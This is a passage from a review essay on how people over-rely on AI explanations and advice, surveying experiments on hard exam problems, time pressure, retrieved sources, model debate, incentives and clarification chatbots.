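Fact-checking is a more realistic test of explanations that are easy to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations did not over-rely on incorrect advice any more than people who saw no explanation. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which broad summaries led people to wrong conclusions. It also warns that someone could make such an explanation highly persuasive by choosing the evidence selectively.

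*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It reports that improving on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject. That makes sense, because a reader who has only the AI's text can judge whether it is coherent but often not whether it is true.

### Wrong answers to hard exam problems

The most relevant recent experiment used problems that participants could seldom solve. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out long working before it answers. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw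 only the answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers they accepted | Right answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| An explanation arguing that it was right | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full working | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| A summary of the working | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 46.9% | 67.7% |

On these hard problems, people accepted about four more wrong answers per 100 when they saw one-sided explanations, and no more when they saw the model's working. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the interval around the four runs from roughly ten fewer to 18 more. The explanations seem to have increased people's acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

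Palod and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that one-sided explanations and the model's working increased "false trust", which they define as the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. By that measure, however, neither increased false trust. It was highest with bare answers, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 41.9% for the working. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the bare-answer figure in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which is probably right.

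Before showing the AI's answer, they also asked participants whether they could solve each problem. This comes close to testing whether unfamiliarity changes the effect of explanations. The table shows false trust for each group of answers.

| | Answer alone | One-sided explanation | Full working |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 51.0% | 37.3% | 41.3% |
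| "I cannot solve this" | 54.3% | 53.6% | 43.9% |

When people see only the AI's answer, false trust is nearly twice as high on problems they couldn't solve as on problems they thought they knew. Adding a one-sided explanation raises false trust by four points on familiar problems, lowers it by 14 points on problems people might have solved, and hardly changes it on the rest. If explanations misled people more on unfamiliar problems, they should have raised false trust more there than on familiar ones.

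These figures are too weak to rule that out. Palod and colleagues give no statistical tests for the split, and some of the groups must be tiny. One of the familiar groups, for example, has an accuracy of 76.9%, which is what 10 right judgements out of 13 would give. Only people who said they knew the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's, so the rows differ in more than familiarity. False trust can also fall because people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

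Other evidence also suggests that people often rely on AI for hard questions even without an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time, so adding an explanation could have raised agreement by about 22 percentage points at most. Participants agreed with right answers less often (67.2%) and spent longer on them.

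This suggests that the choice of questions may also make people seem easy to mislead on hard ones. If researchers define a hard question as one that most people get wrong, they will tend to select questions with a tempting wrong answer. Many participants who agreed with the AI's error might have made the same mistake without the AI. The paper warns that its result probably reflects its choice of questions. Fan and colleagues also found more trust in wrong answers to medium and hard questions than to easy ones, but they had no group that saw answers without explanations.

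People may accept answers they can't judge whether or not the answers come with reasons. If so, explanations should add little on unfamiliar subjects. Danry and colleagues' results fit this, since deceptive explanations had an extra effect when people judged news headlines but not when they judged trivia. However, headlines and trivia differ in many other ways.

There is fairly good evidence that people rely more on an AI's wrong answers when the task is harder, but little sign that difficulty makes misleading explanations more effective. A proper test would give people easy and hard versions of the same problem, and show the wrong answers either alone or with an explanation that hides the error.

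### When difficulty puts people off, or ease makes them careless

Some people trust the AI less when a task is hard. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) found that groups making decisions with an AI's help disagreed with it more and were less accurate when tasks were complex and uncertain. They were presumably rejecting good advice, which is the opposite of what individuals did in the trip-planning experiment. Group members who are unsure can turn to one another, not just to the AI.

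A complicated explanation may also make people doubt the answer. In the exam experiment, participants found the model's full working unhelpful 43.5% of the time. They accepted only 35.6% of those answers as correct, compared with 86.7% when they found the working helpful. They were right about 66.7% of the answers whose working they found unhelpful and only 55.8% of the others. But participants rated the working after judging the answer, so rejecting an answer may have led them to call its working unhelpful.

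However, Chen and colleagues cite studies in which AI errors misled people especially when explanations were overly complex. People can take a confusing explanation as a sign that the AI is unreliable or that it is more capable than they are, and it isn't clear what determines which. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment where people were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. A contradiction is easy to notice even on a hard task, so it may prompt doubt where complexity alone would not.

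People were least likely to accept wrong suggestions on the easy mazes, probably because they could see the answer almost at a glance and hardly needed to decide whether to check. Easy tasks could still make people careless if they assume that an AI can't get them wrong. In the example above, someone who puts the chance of an error on the easier task at 5% instead of 20% would expect to gain only 0.45 points and lose 1 point by checking, so they would skip it. The danger is realistic because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find simple while succeeding at things they find difficult.

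Tedious tasks are more likely to make people careless, because they involve many simple steps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which AI suggestions had helped or harmed people's judgement. On some tedious or demanding questions, a careful person could find the right answer alone, but people seemed to use even a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of working carefully. Suggestions helped when they made the right answer easier to verify, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. People also sometimes rejected suggestions about long texts, apparently because they had already formed a strong opinion while reading. This is the researchers' interpretation of how the questions differed, and they were studying suggested answers more than the reasons given for them.

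People would correct their own carelessness if they quickly learned where an AI fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

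Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Based on the tool's success rate alone, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell much less than the tool's record would justify. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected people to find failures on simple tasks more alarming. Their participants also saw every failure clearly marked, whereas someone who accepts a wrong answer to a hard question may never learn that it was wrong.

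## Do more time, outside sources or incentives help people resist?

Material that people can check for themselves seems to protect them better than extra time or payment for being right. No safeguard is reliable, though, and few experiments separate the effect of an AI's reasons from the effect of its answer. Safeguards also depend on people using them. The asthma patient may have a free evening, a search engine and a neighbour who is a nurse, and still not make use of any of them. Experimenters usually control only what people have, so when a safeguard fails, it may be because it doesn't work or because hardly anyone used it.

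### Time

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien, although nothing happened when it ran out.

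In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| AI's advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

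When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 29). Yet accuracy barely fell, while people working without AI did much worse under time pressure. The AI's help added 11 points for people with plenty of time and 23 points for people in a hurry. Some of the extra over-reliance was also harmless, because an inferior medicine still treated the alien and earned half marks.

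The other experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 56% with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared.

These experiments can't show whether time pressure makes explanations more misleading or just makes people copy the answer, because all the advice came with an explanation. They do suggest that over-reliance is partly a stable trait, since people who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. But neither the Big Five traits nor need for cognition significantly predicted over-reliance, perhaps because Swaroop and colleagues measured each with only a few questions.

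Newer work on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the average weight of advice rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. This measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

A much larger experiment found that time pressure barely changed how often people followed wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people seven trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem, along with a chatbot they could consult if they wished. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per problem. When people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the 30-second limit and 74.6% of the time without it.

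The timer still lowered accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on a problem where no chatbot was available. But it didn't make people more likely to follow the chatbot. They followed its right answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time after asking.

The two results may differ because the tasks required different kinds of checking. Working through an alien's rules takes about a minute, so a time limit can leave people unable to do it. A tempting answer to a trick problem looks right at a glance, so few people may have checked it, however long they had. The effect of time pressure also depends on when it applies. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people who had already answered usually relied on the AI less when they had little time to reconsider, presumably because keeping one's first answer is quickest.

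Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, start from decisions made under risk and time pressure. But they reviewed only six studies, and their summaries don't mention any that varied how much time people had. Their most useful observation is that, in one of the studies, people who saw an AI make mistakes lowered their trust ratings more than they reduced their reliance on it.

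Removing a deadline does not necessarily make people careful. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, which tested judgement problems without AI, reports clear evidence that hurrying made answers worse, but only doubtful evidence that slowing down made them slightly better.

### Explanations that nobody reads

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) was designed to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants had hardly looked at them. The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a choice, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others were shown the importance of each fact through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

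In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well, and the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed. Some people may have read it and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong. The participants did take the task seriously, as they were right 65.5% of the time alone and 72.3% after seeing the AI's prediction.

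They read selectively, spending about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that people scrutinize a misleading explanation least when it supports a mistake they have already made.

Paying more attention didn't necessarily protect people. The text and bar chart explanations held people's attention longest and also changed the most minds. Among people without experience of AI, the text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22. Among people with such experience, the factor calculated from the same model is about 1.8.

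This is one of the few direct signs that a personal characteristic changes the effect of an explanation. Among people who read the text and started with the right answer, inexperienced people gave up their answer 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 36.9% for experienced people. But inexperienced people also accepted more good advice (76.7% against 51.1%), so experience may have made people more sceptical in general. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers tested several other interactions.

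These findings complicate every experiment that assumes participants read what they saw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation misleads 20 out of every 100 people who read it and has no effect on anyone else. If only 40% of participants read it, the measured effect will be eight per 100, which is right for that audience but far too low for people who read the explanation. If the presence of an explanation also reassures people who don't read it, the measured effect will combine that reassurance with the effect of the reasons given.

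Researchers can't solve this by analysing only the people who read the explanation, because those people may have chosen to read it when they were unsure, and unsure people are easier to sway. Reading time is also an imperfect measure, since someone can take in a few highlighted words in two seconds. Asking about the explanation's content after each case would show who had read it, but would also encourage people to read more carefully.

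### Sources people can check

Outside sources let readers check an AI's answer instead of relying only on its explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Chenglei Si and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers fact-checked claims. Some read ChatGPT's explanation of whether a claim was true, and others read passages retrieved by a search system. Both groups were about equally accurate, and the people with explanations were faster, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing both together worked no better than showing the passages alone.

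More recent work on fact-checking suggests the same. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters over-relied on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only its search results and evidence. This second version also left out the verdict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Even so, an assistant that finds evidence and leaves the conclusion to the reader may be safer than one that argues for a conclusion.

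*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), separates the effects of explanations and sources more clearly. On its difficult factual questions, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI also gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictory statements. The contradictions presumably helped because readers could notice them without knowing anything about the subject.

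A chatbot that contradicts itself is therefore less dangerous than one that is consistently wrong. If developers removed the contradictions but not the underlying errors, they would take away a useful warning.

Sources protect people only if they open them and find something relevant. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, citations made participants trust wrong answers more when they had little chance to follow the citations up. Spillner and colleagues remark, from their own use of language models, that people often notice a source is there without considering what it says. Si and colleagues avoided that problem by showing people the passages directly. When a chatbot shows a row of links, readers have to open and read the pages themselves, and the asthma patient would also have to find the page that mentions carbon dioxide instead of one that repeats the advice about speaking in full sentences.

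### Hearing the other side

An opposing argument can help readers notice a flaw they wouldn't look for themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a long story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but the models could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges who followed the debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. They also did better than judges who heard from a single model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer.

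This is good evidence that argument can help people who lack the relevant knowledge. But because the quotations were verified, the study partly tested the effect of reliable sources. Each debate also had only two possible answers, so one model always argued for the right one. If two chatbots discussed the asthma case, both might recommend waiting and disagree only about whether to wait 24 or 48 hours.

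Later tests with human judges had less impressive results. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted about seven fewer wrong answers per 100 than people who saw bare answers, and about seven more right answers per 100. Both changes are improvements, but the estimate for wrong answers is uncertain, with an interval from about 21 fewer to seven more. Si and colleagues found that explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people who read them were no more accurate than those who read the retrieved passages.

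In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people two explanations for each claim about COVID-19, one based on the claim's language and the other on who had made or shared it. When the explanations agreed, people identified misinformation better than with either one alone. When the explanations conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some participants who saw conflicting explanations examined the reasons and wanted more evidence, while others chose the explanation that matched what they already believed.

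This result may differ from Khan and colleagues' because the two explanations in this experiment didn't respond to each other. Readers had to work out for themselves which one to believe, whereas a debater can point to the particular sentence that defeats the other side's argument. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study also had genuine quotations, which gave them a reason to prefer one argument over another.

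Agreement among several AI systems can mislead people, since the systems may share an error. A patient who asks three chatbots the same question may get little more than one opinion if the models learned from similar text. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from panels of AIs, also considers that a majority view may pressure people to conform.

### Payment and accountability

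Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on AI partly to save effort. If so, a reward for being right should make them check more, and it did in their maze experiments. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times higher with a 1-cent bonus than with a 50-cent one, assuming that the published estimates are on the logistic scale. Highlighting the AI's path, which made checking easier, had a much larger effect, with the odds about 12 times higher when the path was not highlighted.

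Shaw and Nave found a large improvement in an experiment with 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right, while the other group got no rewards or feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
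| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answer after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they weren't simply more suspicious. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents this as the optimistic finding of the research. But the researchers didn't test the bonus and the feedback separately, and feedback is probably more powerful, because someone who learns within seconds that the chatbot was wrong has a strong reason to doubt it next time. The asthma patient wouldn't get that feedback until they were in hospital.

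It is also unclear whether these people became harder to mislead or just better at the problems. They improved by 22 points when working without the chatbot, but by only 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with working alone, using a faulty chatbot lowered their scores by 19 points, while it lowered the scores of people without the bonus and feedback by 12. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from a faulty chatbot.

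Other payments have achieved less. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. It didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI assistant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that money at stake made people readier to admit that they didn't know an answer, which is often the most useful thing a person can conclude. But AI advice made them less ready to admit it, with or without the money. The stakes did improve accuracy among people who had advice, by making them override it more often. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

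Payment seems to have worked best on mazes and trick problems, where everything a person needs is on the screen. It can motivate someone to check an unfamiliar fact, but it can't give them the knowledge they may need to do so. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), researchers have hardly explored how incentives work when people decide with AI advice.

Accountability has received even less attention in research on explanations, but an older study of automation suggests that its effect depends on what people are accountable for. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Making students accountable for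 other parts of the task didn't have this benefit. Holding doctors accountable for how many patients they see may therefore fail to reduce automation bias, or may even increase it.

People can also protect themselves by not asking the AI. In an earlier experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 359 people, participants high in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. Once they had asked, they followed its wrong answers about as often as other people did. Avoiding the chatbot therefore seems to explain more of their advantage than rejecting its faulty answers, although the Wharton article describes analytical people as more likely to notice and reject them. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did predict rejecting wrong answers in that experiment, but it didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot's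 advice in the experiment on time pressure.

### Asking for clarification

A conversation lets people ask about what an explanation left out, but they have to realise that something is missing. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about accurate explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees mostly understood what the explanations showed, but when asked for something an explanation didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, some saw a curve of how an applicant's score would change with one factor, and took its shape as evidence of how important that factor was.

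Neither a dashboard with more explanations nor an ordinary chatbot that chose an explanation to suit each question reliably corrected these mistakes. People who think they already know the answer have no reason to ask, and another explanation may answer a new question without correcting the earlier misreading.

The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation contains the information needed to answer a user's question. If it doesn't, the chatbot says so, explains why the user's inference doesn't follow and offers an explanation that does contain the information. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, for both types of explanation tested.

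That is encouraging for accurate explanations that people misread. The chatbot could correct users because its designers knew the limits of each explanation method and had built that knowledge into it. It would be much harder to build a chatbot that warned the asthma patient about its own error. The study measured understanding, so it doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support for planning meals with diabetes, with 18 people in each group. When people started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, they abandoned their answer in 94 of 203 cases. Neither AI-generated questions nor asking users for their own input significantly improved accuracy. The researchers suspect that these methods demanded too much effort and made people too critical of the AI, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

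### What it costs to resist

Every safeguard takes time. Si and colleagues' participants took longer to read retrieved passages than to read an explanation, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Among hurried people in the alien experiment, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 55 seconds per case, while those who saw the advice first took 41. The group that answered first was two percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An emergency department that skipped a safeguard might make more errors but still treat more patients correctly, because it could see more patients in the same time.

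Safeguards can also make people reject good advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A safeguard that makes people reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers prevents 20 errors. If it also makes them reject three more of every 100 right answers, they reject 27 more right ones. The safeguard is then worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least 1.35 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It doesn't for someone asking a chatbot which film to watch, but it clearly does for the asthma patient, who would lose an evening to an unnecessary hospital trip but could die if he stayed at home when he needed treatment.

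Designers could reduce both drawbacks by slowing down only the people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues explored this by dividing participants according to how much they over-relied on the advice. On hard cases under time pressure, the over-reliers got 70% right when they had to answer before seeing the advice, compared with 55% when the advice came first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small. The approach also requires a system to observe people for a while before it can identify the over-reliers, so it wouldn't work for someone who asks a chatbot a single urgent medical question.
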